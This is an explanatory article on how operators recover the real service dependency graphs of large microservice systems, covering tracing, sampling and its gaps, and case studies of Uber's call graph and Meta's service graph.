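# Recovering the actual service dependency graph of large microservice systems

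## What a service dependency graph is and why operators have to recover it

A service dependency graph is a map of which programs in a large software system rely on which others. Large online businesses usually run as many programs that exchange messages over a network. A shop's website, for example, may have one program that draws the pages, another that converts currencies and another that takes payments. The biggest internet companies run thousands of such programs, and different teams write them and keep changing them. As a result, operators often lack a complete and current list of which programs call which, and they have to recover it from the source code or from the behaviour of the running system.

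### Services, endpoints and calls

Engineers call each of these programs a service, or a microservice, a name that a group of software architects settled on in May 2012. A service does one job, its team deploys it separately, and other programs call it over the network. A busy service runs as many identical copies, called instances, which still count as one service. The named operations a service offers callers are its endpoints. For example, an accounts service might have one endpoint for looking up a customer and another for changing an address.

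A request from one service to another is a remote procedure call, or RPC. An ordinary procedure call runs another part of the same program, and RPC software lets a programmer write nearly the same line of code to run something on a different machine. This makes dependencies easy to create and easy to overlook. A program that uses a shared code library normally names it in a configuration file, where a tool can find it, but a dependency on a service may be only a web address somewhere in the source code, as Baltes, Pfitzmann and colleagues point out in *Visually Analyzing Company-wide Software Service Dependencies* (2023), a case study of the business-software company SAP.

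The older arrangement is the monolith, one large program that contains everything, which makes coordination between teams difficult. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, recalls that in 1998 every development team at the company worked on the same application and had to coordinate every release with every other team. *From Monolithic to Distributed Architectures* (2019) quotes him as saying that Amazon responded by splitting the application into services and the organisation into small autonomous teams.

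Netflix split its program into separate services so that developers could release changes faster. *Migrating to Microservices* (2014), the slides of a London talk by Adrian Cockcroft, formerly the company's cloud architect, compares this approach with Etsy's. Etsy kept a monolith, and its developers queued to release their changes in groups of eight but still managed 50 updates a day. At Netflix, each developer ran a separate service, released it with "no waiting, no meetings" and could undo a release in seconds, which allowed hundreds of independent updates. This independence also lets developers add calls to other people's services without a meeting.

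### The whole graph and the calls of one request

The graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is the set of services and E is a set of ordered pairs. The pair (u, v) is in E when service u calls service v, and a drawing shows it as an arrow from u to v. Failures spread in the opposite direction, from the called service to its caller. If u calls v and v calls w, a failure at w can reach u even without an arrow between them. A failure at w might therefore affect any service from which a chain of arrows leads to w. The blast radius of w is the set of services that its failure or change does affect. This set can be smaller, since a well-written caller may keep working without a response.

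A call graph, by contrast, belongs to a single request. A customer who opens a product page sets off one group of calls, and a customer who pays sets off another, perhaps with some services in common. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) illustrates the relation with one dependency graph and the three call graphs that make it up. If an operator has recorded n requests, and the calls made for them form the sets E₁ to Eₙ, the observed dependency graph has the arrows

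E(observed) = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ.

An arrow that none of the n requests used is missing from the sum, however large n is. (Usage varies. In *Unveiling Graph Structures in Microservices*, for instance, "call graph" means the map of the whole system with endpoint names written on the arrows.)

The difference matters to inspectors as well as engineers. A system is legible if an inspector can find out, with acceptable effort, which parts acted, what each called and what passed between them. A correct dependency graph supplies only some of this information. For example, it shows that the checkout service calls the payments service, but not whether it did so for a particular order or what it sent.

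### What operators need the graph for

Operators most often use a service dependency graph to diagnose problems. A page may load slowly because of a service several calls away from the one that renders it. Landau, Blanken and colleagues explain in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (2025) that an engineer with a graph can narrow the search to the services that were communicating during the slowdown. The graph also helps a team judge how much reliability it can promise, because no service can be more reliable than the services it cannot work without.

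For maintenance, operators have to trace dependencies in the opposite direction, to find out who still uses a given service. Before SAP retires an old service, every team that depends on it has to switch to something else. After Baltes and colleagues built a tool for viewing the company's records, people from another team soon asked to use it to find out which services still relied on ones already marked for retirement, and some fully released services did.

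The graph shows security teams how far an intruder could get from one compromised service, and it can be the basis for a rule about which services may call each other. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article by Google engineers in Communications of the ACM, describes such a rule. Each program carries a list of the RPCs its owners expect it to send, and the RPC software checks every outgoing call against the list. Owners choose how the software handles unlisted calls. Most have it block them in test systems but only report them in production, for fear that a gap in the list would cause an outage.

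The same article is largely about cycles. If services A and B each need the other to start, neither can start after both have stopped. In one outage it describes, the source code system failed and took down the documentation server, so engineers could not read the instructions for repairing the source code system. To look for cycles, an engineer can draw an arrow for every RPC between services and try to order the services so that each comes after everything it depends on. Such an order exists exactly when the graph has no cycle, and it is also the order in which to restart everything after a total failure. Some cycles are harmless, such as those among copies of one service that check their data against each other, and an engineer can treat such a group as a single node. The search is reliable only if the list of arrows is complete and accurate.

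### The believed, the permitted and the exercised list

"The dependencies of a service" can mean three different lists, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

The believed dependencies are those that people remember or have written down in places such as whiteboard drawings, design documents and the company's registry. SAP keeps a careful registry, a central database of hundreds of services in which the team behind each service declares which others it requires. Baltes and colleagues still found quality problems in it, which they attribute to differing standards among the source systems, missing information and processing errors. Their pictures showed services with no declared dependencies and entries with blank fields, but they would not have shown a problem with a service that declared three dependencies and used four.

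The permitted dependencies are the calls that the code could make under some configuration and circumstances, including calls behind a feature that nobody has switched on. They can far outnumber the calls made in practice. The Google paper *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* warns that identical programs may have very different dependencies in different settings, so finding the code for a call in a program is a poor predictor of whether the program depends on that service.

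The exercised dependencies are the calls that services make in operation over a given period, such as the last hour or month. They are a subset of the permitted dependencies, because services can make only the calls that their code permits. The believed dependencies may omit calls that are in either list and include calls that are in neither.

The lists drift apart because splitting the program lets teams work independently and release often, so a drawing starts going out of date the day somebody makes it. Klein and Klein (2024) report in *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* that service owners at Google know their own callers and the services they call directly, but little beyond. At the start of 2022, the company discovered that Google Pay's purchase history page was fetching merchants' details from a data store deep inside Google Maps. The Maps engineers had built the store only for internal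 work, and its owners did not know that Google Pay's users depended on it. Further investigation found about 30 services in Search, Ads and Commerce that relied on internal parts of Maps in the same way. Google's existing company-wide tools for tracing requests made the discovery possible, but the dependency was in use before anybody looked.

The calls a service has made differ from the calls it is permitted to make because some are rare. Some occur only when a service shuts down or crashes, so a list compiled from past traffic will lack them. The Google engineers advise owners to add such calls by hand and to wait a long time before blocking any unlisted call.

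Queues and shared databases cause a subtler gap, because they can make one service depend on another without calling it. Klein and Klein give an example from Google Business Profile, where merchants edit their map entries. Edits went into a queue for a moderation system to process later. The queue was meant to let moderation fail without merchants noticing. But the queue and the moderation system used the same database, and when that database had problems, 12% of merchants could not create a listing and 1% could not edit one. A graph of only the calls between the two services misses this dependency, so the engineer has to add the database as its own node. Queues also interfere with tools that trace requests. At Google, the label that travels with a request from service to service most often gets lost when work passes to a separate thread pool or goes through a queue.

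*Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, written by Google engineers, says that in a company with more than 100 microservices it is "unlikely that employees could draw ...", and equally unlikely that they could guarantee that a new dependency will not create a cycle. The paper attributes this partly to the number of services and partly to how engineers keep track of them. The owner of a few large programs can easily draw the diagram, but the Financial Times had more than 150 microservices in just one part of its technology, and Google, Netflix and Twitter each have thousands, too many for people to diagram. Engineers first keep the knowledge in their heads and on whiteboards, which is enough for a small system, but it goes out of date as services appear, change and disappear. Services bought from other companies add dependencies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see.

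The figure of 100 is a judgement from experience. The engineers report no trial in which staff drew a diagram and someone checked it. The cases that Klein and Klein collected are firmer evidence for the same conclusion, though they also come from Google. Splitting a system into services is not the only cause of the problem. Klein and Klein remark that monoliths often have it too, but there the tangled dependencies are between functions inside the program, which call each other without using a network.

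### The "death star" pictures

Software often draws the graph of a large system as a ball so dense with lines that no single line is visible. Engineers call this a death star diagram, after the spherical battle station in *Star Wars*. *An open-source benchmark suite for microservices and their hardware-software implications* (2019) describes the usual version, in which services are points around a circle and the lines across it are their interactions. By 2019 the nickname was common enough for researchers to name a set of test applications DeathStarBench.

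The earliest datable use of the name "Death Star" for architecture diagrams found so far is in a talk by Adrian Cockcroft at Monitorama, a conference on monitoring software, in Portland in May 2014. insideHPC's *Adrian Cockcroft Keynote from Monitorama 2014* (2014) includes the video. An attendee's notes, *Please, no More Minutes, Milliseconds, Monoliths… Or Monitoring Tools!* (2014), have an entry for the diagrams. The notes put the nickname in quotation marks, so it may already have been in circulation. The text of Cockcroft's London slides from March 2014 mentions tools that draw the flow of requests but does not use the name.

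The origin of Amazon's picture is less clear. In an undated forum thread, *Undoing the Amazon Death Star link?*, one participant links to a Twitter post by Vogels and another mentions a "2008 microservice Tweet", but this isn't enough to establish when the picture appeared or who first gave it the name.

These pictures show that the graph is crowded when drawn all at once. They don't prove that a company has lost track of its own system, though people sometimes cite them as proof. To draw one, the software needs a list of services and connections, which the owner can search even if nobody can read the drawing. Uber's tracing software drew the picture of part of its system that appears in a book from Packt, and Netflix now keeps a live map of thousands of services that engineers can query, according to InfoQ's *How Netflix Maps Thousands of Microservices in Real-Time* (2026). Cockcroft's complaint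 was about display, and he wanted hierarchy so that a viewer could look at groups of services as well as single ones. How readable a diagram is doesn't show whether the list behind it is correct.

### Precision, recall and a small example

Precision and recall measure how correct a list of dependencies is. Precision is the share of listed dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of real dependencies that are listed. For example, an invented shop has five services (Storefront, Catalogue, Checkout, Payments and Accounts) and six real dependencies. The team's diagram has five arrows, four of which represent real dependencies.

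| Dependency (caller → called) | Real? | On the diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Storefront → Catalogue | yes | yes |
| Storefront → Checkout | yes | yes |
| Checkout → Payments | yes | yes |
| Checkout → Accounts | yes | yes |
| Catalogue → Accounts | yes | no |
| Payments → Accounts | yes | no |
| Catalogue → Payments | no | yes |

Precision is 4/5 = 0.80 and recall is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two arrows are missing because Catalogue only recently began requesting the customer's country from Accounts, to show local prices, and Payments calls Accounts only for refunds. The incorrect arrow from Catalogue to Payments dates from when Payments held the exchange rates.

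If Accounts fails, the engineer on duty has to say whether customers can still browse the catalogue. On the diagram, only Checkout calls Accounts and only Storefront calls Checkout, so the engineer concludes that buying is at risk and browsing is safe. But Catalogue also calls Accounts, so browsing may fail too. The failure can reach all four other services, twice as many as the diagram suggests. The false arrow does less harm, since it would only lead the engineer to waste some time on Catalogue if Payments failed. For questions about outages, low recall is therefore usually more dangerous than low precision, and a recall of 0.67 doesn't show which arrows are missing or how much depends on them.

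The arithmetic also requires a trusted list of the six real dependencies, called the ground truth. Operators do not have this list, and if they did, they would not need the diagram. Without the ground truth, precision is easier to estimate than recall, because someone can check each arrow in the diagram. To estimate recall, someone has to find the real dependencies missing from the diagram.

### Static and dynamic recovery

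Static recovery derives the graph from source code and configuration files without running the system. Dynamic recovery derives it from the running system's traces, logs or network traffic. Roughly, a static method aims to recover the permitted list and a dynamic method the exercised one. Manglaras, Farkas and colleagues make this distinction in *Distributed Architecture Reconstruction of Polyglot and Multi-Repository Microservice Projects* (2026) and observe that most research has used dynamic methods. They suspect this is partly because each programming language and framework expresses calls in its own way, so no single code analysis can cover them all.

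A trace records one request's path through the system, and each span in it records one piece of work in one service. Services produce spans only if they have instrumentation, which is code added to report what they do. Landau and colleagues note that old or bought-in services without instrumentation leave gaps in the map. Many operators also use sampling, recording only a fraction of requests to limit the cost.

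Researchers mostly test these methods on small systems whose dependencies they already know. Ripple, for example, attaches an identifier to network traffic to find out which programs are communicating. Landau and colleagues tested it on three demonstration applications with 16 to 34 dependencies each, and it reached 100% precision and recall in most of nine scenarios.

It is uncertain how far such results carry over to a large company. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports that three minutes of watching events in the operating system produced a graph of 32 dependencies among 20 services. But the researchers had written the 20 services themselves and sent requests to each at a fixed rate, so most connections carried almost the same traffic. In real systems, a few connections carry most of the traffic, and many others are used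 rarely or only under particular conditions. The researchers write that they have "no evidence about coverage or attribution accuracy" for traffic of that kind.

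## Uber's call graph, drawn from request traces

Uber built its service dependency graph by tracing a sample of live requests and combining the traces. The company reported about 500 services in autumn 2015 and more than 2,000 by early 2017 (Uber, 2017). Later accounts put the number at over 3,000 (Uber, 2018) and over 4,000 (Uber, 2019). The 2017 account lists a loss of visibility among the drawbacks of splitting up the company's monoliths.

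### How a trace becomes part of a graph

Distributed tracing came to Uber from Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a system that had been tracing requests through nearly all of Google's production programs for over two years. Dependencies between these programs changed while they ran and could not be determined from configuration files alone, so a team at Google inferred them from traces. Uber added "Dapper-style" tracing to its network software in early 2015, then built a full tracing system, Jaeger, which it later released for anyone to use.

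When a customer of the invented shop pays for an order, the request reaches Storefront without any tracing information. The Jaeger library inside Storefront gives the request a random number, the trace ID, and decides whether to record the request. Storefront then starts a span, which has its own ID and a start time. When Storefront calls Checkout, the library adds the trace ID and the ID of Storefront's span to the message. Checkout starts its own span, with Storefront's span as the parent, and passes on the trace ID and its own span ID when it calls Payments and Accounts. In Uber's early network protocol, this information took 25 bytes per call.

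Each service sends its finished spans to an agent, a small program on the same machine, which forwards them to collectors and from there to storage. The spans travel separately from the request, so the customer doesn't have to wait for them. They come from several machines and in no particular order, but the shared trace ID shows that they belong together, and the parent IDs show who called whom:

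| Span | Service | Parent span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storefront | none |
| 2 | Checkout | 1 |
| 3 | Payments | 2 |
| 4 | Accounts | 2 |

To turn this into a graph, a program takes every span that has a parent and draws an arrow from the parent's service to the span's service. This trace gives Storefront → Checkout, Checkout → Payments and Checkout → Accounts. A trace from a customer who is only browsing adds Storefront → Catalogue and Catalogue → Accounts. Together, the two traces recover five of the shop's six real dependencies, including one that the team's diagram lacked. They miss Payments → Accounts, which the shop uses only for refunds. *CRISP* (Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on analysing Uber's traces, reports that a stream-processing program at the company adds the arrows as the spans come in.

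All of this depends on every service passing the IDs along. This was easier at Google, where nearly all programs communicated through one RPC framework and engineers had to change only a few shared libraries. Even so, Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate their coverage, because a program that emits no spans is invisible to the tracing system. Uber's services were written in four main languages and used a variety of frameworks. By early 2017, hundreds of these services had Jaeger. *CRISP* (Chabbi, Zhang and Ramanathan, 2021), a blog post about the same tool, put the coverage at "most services". *The Tale of Errors in Microservices* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that all services were covered.

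A service that has the library can still lose the IDs, for instance when work goes through a queue, as at Google. The work gets done as usual, but the calls that follow look like a new trace that belongs to no customer, and the graph can lose a real arrow. At TikTok, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services. (Traces can also lose spans outright, which Meta has measured, or contradict one another, as some of Alibaba's published ones do.)

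### What sampling leaves out

When Google's engineers recorded every request on a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16%. Recording one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect, and Google's busiest services recorded as few as one in 10,000. Lee and colleagues report that Uber records less than 1% of requests, which still came to about 840 million traces a day by 2024.

The chance of missing a dependency is easy to calculate. Suppose n requests a day follow a certain path, and the system records each request with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it records none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that the path shows up at least once is

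P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in 10,000, this gives:

| Requests using the path each day | Seen within a day | Within two weeks | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 13% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the shop issues 1,000 refunds a day, the engineers have about a one-in-ten chance each day of finding out that Payments calls Accounts. For a 95% chance, they need about 3/p refunds, or 30,000.

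Sigelman and colleagues argue that low sampling rates do little harm in busy services, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. This is reasonable for performance problems, since a pattern rare enough to escape sampling also slows down few customers, but less so for dependencies. A service may call its backup database only when the main one is down, so sampling may miss the call that matters most during an outage.

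It is fair to assume that separate requests are recorded independently if the library picks them at random. Calls within one request are not independent, because Jaeger samples once, at the point of entry, and records either all of the request's calls or none. A request that calls Accounts 500 times therefore gives only one chance to record the arrow to Accounts, so n must be the number of requests.

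The sampling probability p also varies across the system. Uber uses adaptive sampling, which aims for a roughly constant number of traces from each entry point, and Google was moving to a similar scheme in 2010. This helps with quiet entry points, where the system can record a large share of requests, but not with a rare branch behind a busy one. Suppose an entry point receives 100 million requests a day and the target is 10,000 traces. Then p is one in 10,000, and a branch that one request in 100,000 follows has the same one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trace as the shop's refunds.

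When Lee and colleagues examined a week of Uber's traces, customers' apps could call over 3,000 endpoints, but only about 1,300 had enough traffic to use in the study (the abstract gives 1,900). Lee and colleagues explain that some endpoints go unused for many days because they serve special situations such as holiday themes, unsubscribing or cancelling a payment. A graph made from one week's traces would therefore contain little information about how a payment is cancelled, even if the tracing software worked well.

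### Uber's account of 2020

*Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, July 2020) puts the number of critical services at Uber at around 2,200. This may be lower than the previous year's total because it counts only critical services. To find the root cause of a problem, engineers had to work through about 50 services belonging to 12 teams. Building a simple feature often meant changing several services with different owners. Some services that looked independent had to be deployed together for any change to be safe. Gluck calls such services a networked monolith.

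His post includes a picture of Uber's architecture in mid-2018, drawn from Jaeger traces. The post doesn't give the number of traces used or the period they cover, so a reader cannot estimate how many dependencies are missing.

The picture was also two years old when Gluck published it, and Uber had calculated that the half-life of one of its services was 1.5 years. If services turn over at a steady rate, a fraction 2^(−t/1.5) of them remains after t years, so only about 40% of the services in the picture would still have existed in the same form. In a fleet of 2,200, losing or replacing half the services in 1.5 years averages about two a day.

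Because of this turnover, collecting traces for longer to make up for sampling improves recall but reduces precision. A path used 100 times a day has a 97% chance of appearing in a year's traces, but Uber would replace or retire about 37% of its services over that year, so the graph would include many arrows to services that no longer exist. Two weeks of traces would contain very few dead services, but the same path would have only a 13% chance of appearing. An operator can reduce this trade-off by dating each arrow and checking the old ones, but that requires a way to distinguish dead dependencies from rare ones.

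### Cutting a trace down to its critical path

Even a complete trace may be too large for an engineer to read. By 2022, Uber had about 4,000 services with about 40,000 endpoints. (The blog post from a few months earlier gives nearly 100,000 operations, so the number of endpoints depends on how one counts.) Zhang and colleagues write that an endpoint's call graph commonly had thousands of nodes, with chains of calls 25 deep and up to 40 spans running at once. Jaeger showed traces one at a time and did not summarize across them.

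Measurements of more than a million traces suggest that most were smaller. Traces averaged 112 spans, and the longest call chain in each averaged 8.5 calls deep, but the largest trace had 275,000 spans.

The team's tool, CRISP, keeps only the critical path, which is the sequence of work that determined how long the request took. Suppose Checkout takes 100 milliseconds to process an order:

| Work | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
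|---|---|---|
| Checkout, the whole request | 0 | 100 |
| Accounts looks up the address | 10 | 40 |
| Payments authorises the card | 10 | 80 |
| Payments takes the money | 85 | 95 |

CRISP works backwards from the end of the request. The last call to finish took the money, so the path includes Checkout's own work from 95 to 100 milliseconds and Payments from 85 to 95. Before 85, the last call to finish was the card authorisation, at 80. That adds Checkout from 80 to 85 and Payments from 10 to 80, and Checkout's first 10 milliseconds complete the path. If Payments had called other services, CRISP would have repeated the procedure inside the Payments spans. The path contains 80 milliseconds of Payments, 20 of Checkout and none of Accounts, because the address lookup ran while Checkout was waiting for Payments.

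An engineer who wants faster orders should therefore start with Payments, though the gain may be smaller than expected. If authorising the card took 20 milliseconds instead of 70, the address lookup would finish last and the order would take 60 milliseconds, a saving of 40 rather than 50.

At Uber, this cut the average trace from 112 calls to 33. The endpoint that creates an order took six seconds or more for the slowest 5% of requests. Its team used CRISP on 100,000 traces and found, among other things, two lookups that ran one after the other unnecessarily. Another endpoint, which tells drivers their next tasks, made a call that took up 47% of the time in slow traces but was absent from traces of typical speed. A handful of ordinary traces could easily miss that dependency.

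The critical path leaves out some of the services a request depends on. Checkout needs the customer's address, and an order may fail if Accounts is down, but Accounts is not on the path. Zhang and colleagues also found that 10,000 traces gave essentially the same 20 most time-consuming services as a million did. This is good evidence that sampling is safe for finding delays, but not that it is safe for finding rare dependencies, which would not be among the top 20 in either case.

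CRISP also has to handle differences between services' clocks. In Jaeger, the caller's span does not record when each call began and ended, so the tool takes these times from the called service, whose clock may be slightly off. When the team looked at pairs of calls that ran one after the other, more than half appeared to overlap, by up to 1.7 milliseconds. Chabbi and colleagues call the parent-child relationship the only truth in a Jaeger trace. Clock errors do not affect the arrows in a dependency graph, because these come from the parent IDs.

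### Domains, layers, gateways and extensions

CRISP made traces easier to read without changing the system. Uber had already started changing the system itself, through a scheme it calls Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture, or DOMA. Gluck presents DOMA as applying old ideas about organising code to a very large distributed program.

A domain is a group of services that together do one job, such as calculating fares or matching riders with drivers. It can contain a single service or dozens. The Maps organisation, for example, had 80 services in three domains.

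Each domain belongs to one of five layers, and a layer may depend only on those below it. From bottom to top, the layers are infrastructure such as storage and networking, functions that any Uber business could use, functions for one line of business such as rides, features of a particular app, and the edge layer, which exposes services to the outside world. A failure can affect much more near the bottom than near the top, so an engineer can roughly estimate a service's blast radius from its layer. If everybody follows the dependency rule, no cycle can span multiple layers.

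A gateway is the single entrance to a domain. Other domains call the gateway, and it calls whichever services inside it needs.

Extensions let one team add to another team's domain without editing its code. For example, several teams want to run safety or compliance checks when a driver goes online. Under DOMA, each team registers a check that returns yes or no, and the "go online" endpoint runs these checks without containing any of the teams' logic. A second kind of extension lets teams attach their own data to a request, and the core service stores that data or passes it on without decoding it.

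By July 2020, Uber had sorted the 2,200 services into 70 domains, averaging about 31 services each, and had implemented roughly half of the domains. Graphing domains instead of services reduces the number of possible arrows from about 4.8 million (2,200 × 2,199) to 4,830 (70 × 69). Gluck reports that one early user of extensions cut the time to prioritise and integrate a feature from three days to three hours. Platforms reduced the time needed to onboard a new feature by 25–50%, and the cost of supporting a platform often fell by an order of magnitude.

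The company reported these early results itself, without describing how it measured them or comparing them with teams that had not adopted DOMA. The results measure developers' time. Gluck gives no figures on whether call chains became shorter, or whether engineers could now find the cause of a problem without going through 50 services.

### Does a gateway remove dependencies or hide them?

Putting a gateway in front of a domain reduces what its callers depend on. Suppose 100 services each call all ten services in a domain. The call graph has 1,000 arrows without a gateway and 110 with one, because each caller has one arrow to the gateway and the gateway has ten to the services behind it. The callers also no longer need to know which services are inside or how to address them. Uber rewrote two of its largest platforms behind gateways, and hundreds of services depended on each platform. According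 to Gluck, a complete rewrite would not have been feasible if all of those callers had had to change their code.

If a service inside the domain fails, callers that need its answer are still affected, through the gateway instead of directly, and they now depend on the gateway too. A map of the 70 domains doesn't show what happens inside them, so an engineer who relies on it can't see which internal service is at fault.

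The service-level graph also becomes less informative. Its arrows are all correct, but they no longer show which services each caller needs. Suppose a fares domain has one service for quotes and another for receipts, and the booking screen needs only quotes. Before the gateway is added, the graph has an arrow from the booking screen to quotes and none to receipts. Afterwards, it has an arrow from the booking screen to the gateway and arrows from the gateway to both services. If receipts fails, an engineer tracing the arrows back from it would reach the booking screen and wrongly conclude that bookings are at risk.

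Individual traces still show the dependencies that the summed graph hides, as long as the gateway passes on the trace IDs and the relevant requests are sampled. For example, a trace of a booking runs from the screen through the gateway to quotes, where it ends.

Extensions hide some dependencies in a different way. Someone reading the code of the "go online" endpoint would find a loop over registered checks, and would have to look in the register to learn which teams can stop a driver from working. Where a core service passes along data without decoding it, a reader couldn't learn what the data meant from that service's own records.

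### Later accounts, from 2023 to 2026

Uber later built tools that use the graph automatically. One of them, *CheckEnv* (2023), looks for calls between production, which serves real customers, and test environments such as staging. A load test that accidentally reached production could disrupt real trips.

CheckEnv keeps one graph of current calls and another that stores calls by date, so engineers can see how dependencies have changed. It builds them from a table in which each row records a date, a caller, the service it called and the caller's environment. The tool can use these rows to list a service's direct and indirect dependencies and every path from it to production. Uber's load-testing platform was the first to use CheckEnv. Before a test starts, the platform queries CheckEnv for suspicious paths and warns the engineer of any it finds.

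Joining rows in this way can produce paths that no request takes. If A calls B for one purpose and B calls C for another, the table contains both calls, and the tool will list C among A's dependencies. For a warning system, listing a false dependency is probably better than missing a real one. Uber calls the graphs accurate but gives no figures for false warnings or for crossings the tool missed.

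The most recent account is Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Uber's Failover Architecture*, and it contains the best evidence of how much the company's records leave out. Uber now has more than 6,000 services, with what the engineers describe as a tangled dependency graph. The company used to keep enough spare computing capacity for either of its two regions to take over everything if the other failed. To save money, it wanted to switch off less important services during such an emergency. It could do this only if the important ones would carry on without them, and often they would not. (The paper ranks services in tiers by how critical they are to the business, which is a different classification from the layers of 2020.)

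An arrow in the graph shows that one service calls another, but not what happens if the call fails. Uber's engineers therefore searched for what they call fail-close dependencies, where the caller fails along with the service it calls. Their first tool monitored all live production traffic, a few trillion calls a day, whereas Jaeger records only a sample. The tool reported an unsafe dependency if an endpoint consistently returned errors whenever a service it called was failing, and it found 3,041 such dependencies.

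A later tool analyzed the source code of services written in Go and Java and found another 1,114 dependencies. Some were on code paths that run less often, which the first tool had missed, and others were in new code that had not yet gone into production. The engineers don't say how many belong to each group, so the first tool's recall can't be calculated from these figures. The figures do show that watching every call is not enough to find every dependency that matters, because the first tool provided information about a call only if the called service happened to fail while a request was using it.

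Uber also tests by experiment whether important services can run without less important ones. New versions of important services go first to a small zone with 2% of a region's traffic, where the system blocks all calls to the less important services for five minutes and looks for errors. In 45 days, at about 8,000 deployments a week, the tests found three new unsafe dependencies. Bansal and colleagues credit the low number to the code-reading tool, which catches problems earlier. The test's short duration may also help explain it. If a region's customers use a path 1,000 times a day, spread evenly, the chance that anyone uses it in that zone during those five minutes is about 7%.

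A real emergency in January 2026 was a harder test. Uber moved traffic from one region to the other for 17 hours and shut down the less important services, most of which took at least part of an hour to come back. The availability of core trips in the 100 largest cities stayed at 99.97%. This is strong evidence that the main path through the system no longer depended unsafely on the services Uber had shut down, though a failure on a path that few customers use would barely change an average over all trips.

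The engineers didn't need to understand the whole graph to do any of this. They write that the dependencies between services are complex and "not always well understood". They say that, in hindsight, cleaning up those dependencies should ideally have come first, but that it would take several years.

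## Meta's service graph, measured from logs and traces

Uber built its graph from a sample of requests, so the graph could miss a dependency that few requests used. Meta also traces a sample of its requests, but it keeps a separate log of which services run each day and which of them communicate. In *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) studied all the logs Meta had kept, which covered the 22 months to 21 December 2022, and 6.5 million traces from that last day. By their account, only one previous study had focused on a company's whole graph. It looked at ByteDance and counted services from sampled requests.

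### What the logs and the traces record

The log covers every deployed service. The researchers connected two services in the graph if the log showed that they had communicated at least once, so even a call that happens once a day should produce an arrow. However, the paper doesn't test the log against another source, so nobody outside Meta can say what its recall is.

A second log lists endpoints, but it covers only calls made with Thrift, Meta's usual RPC software. Many services also offer endpoints over HTTP, but these have no standard names, so the researchers left them out.

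Neither log shows which request caused a call, so only the traces can connect the calls made for one customer.

Meta's tracing system, Canopy, was already capturing more than a billion traces a day in 2017, according to Kaldor (2017). The 6.5 million traces in the later study were 0.5% of one day's collection, so that day's total was about 1.3 billion. Programmers add trace points to a service's code, and each trace point records an event, such as sending a message. Canopy groups these events into blocks, which correspond roughly to Jaeger's spans.

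Jaeger decides whether to record a request when it enters the system. Canopy lets engineers attach a sampling profile to any service, with rules for which requests to record, how many and in how much detail. A trace can therefore begin halfway along a request's path, with no record of the services before that point, and it can end at a service whose profile stops the recording. Huye and colleagues chose three profiles that cover important parts of the business:

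| Profile | What the requests do | Sampling rule | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | Manage advertisers' campaigns | One request in 10,000, up to 65 traces a second | 3.2 million |
| Fetch | Load notifications in the background | Aims for 1 trace a second | 87,000 |
| RaaS ("ranking as a service") | Rank items such as the posts in a feed | Aims for 25 traces a second | 3.3 million |

The 22 months of service history take up 17 megabytes. Meta keeps traces for only 30 days, and they take up 13.1 petabytes, about 770 million times as much.

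The log covers much more of the graph than the traces do. It lists 18,500 services on the last day. In the 6.5 million traces, at most 620 combinations of service and endpoint appeared often enough to analyse, which meant at least 30 times within a profile. Traces from all of Meta's profiles would show many more combinations, but millions of traces of the same few activities mostly repeat the same small part of the graph.

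### A sparse graph that is still hard to draw

On 21 December 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million instances. The paper's main text gives 393,622 arrows between services. With n services there are n(n − 1) possible arrows, or about 342 million here, so the density of the graph is

393,622 / (18,500 × 18,499) ≈ 0.00115,

or about 0.1%. Of every 870 arrows that could exist, one does.

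Density is a poor measure of how tangled a drawing looks. Even at a low density, nearly 400,000 lines on one page would make a solid ball, like the death star pictures in which everything appears to touch everything else. The invented shop has six arrows out of a possible 20, a density of 30%, yet its diagram is easy to read. If each of n services calls d others on average, the density is d/(n − 1), which shrinks as the company adds services even if no service becomes simpler.

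The graph's low density means that most services don't depend directly on most others. Services with any callers have a median of four, and services that call others call a median of four.

A few services have far more connections than the rest. The most widely used is a vault that stores credentials such as passwords for other services. It has 14,084 callers, about three quarters of all services. Another service, which collects statistics from Meta's machines, calls 5,865 others. Even in a sparse graph, then, the failure of one service might directly affect most of the others. The paper doesn't report how many services depend on a typical service, directly or through other services, so it doesn't show how far a failure could usually spread.

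Researchers without a real graph often generate an artificial one, commonly by assuming a power law, in which the number of services with k connections is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. Meta's graph fits such a law poorly (R² = 0.62, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of endpoints per service fits one very well, with an exponent of −2.23 and R² = 0.99, so services with twice as many endpoints are roughly 4.7 times rarer. Half the services in the endpoint log have only one endpoint, while the main web front end, www, has 11,359. Services with many endpoints are not connected to proportionally more services.

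### Two different counts of the arrows

The same paper's summary of findings gives "over 180,000" arrows, less than half the number in the main text. The paper doesn't explain the difference. *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, a doctoral dissertation (Huye, 2026), repeats both numbers without reconciling them.

The paper's other statistics are more consistent with the smaller number. Services that call anything call 12 others on average. Even if all 18,500 services made calls, and the average was rounded down from just under 12.5, the graph could have only about 231,000 arrows. The larger number, 393,622, may count each connection twice, once at each end, since half of it is about 197,000, but this is a guess. The data Meta released with the study should resolve the question, because one file lists how many services each service calls, and those counts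 add up to the number of arrows.

With 180,000 arrows, the density would be about 0.05%. The graph is sparse either way, but the error matters more when someone compares Meta with another company.

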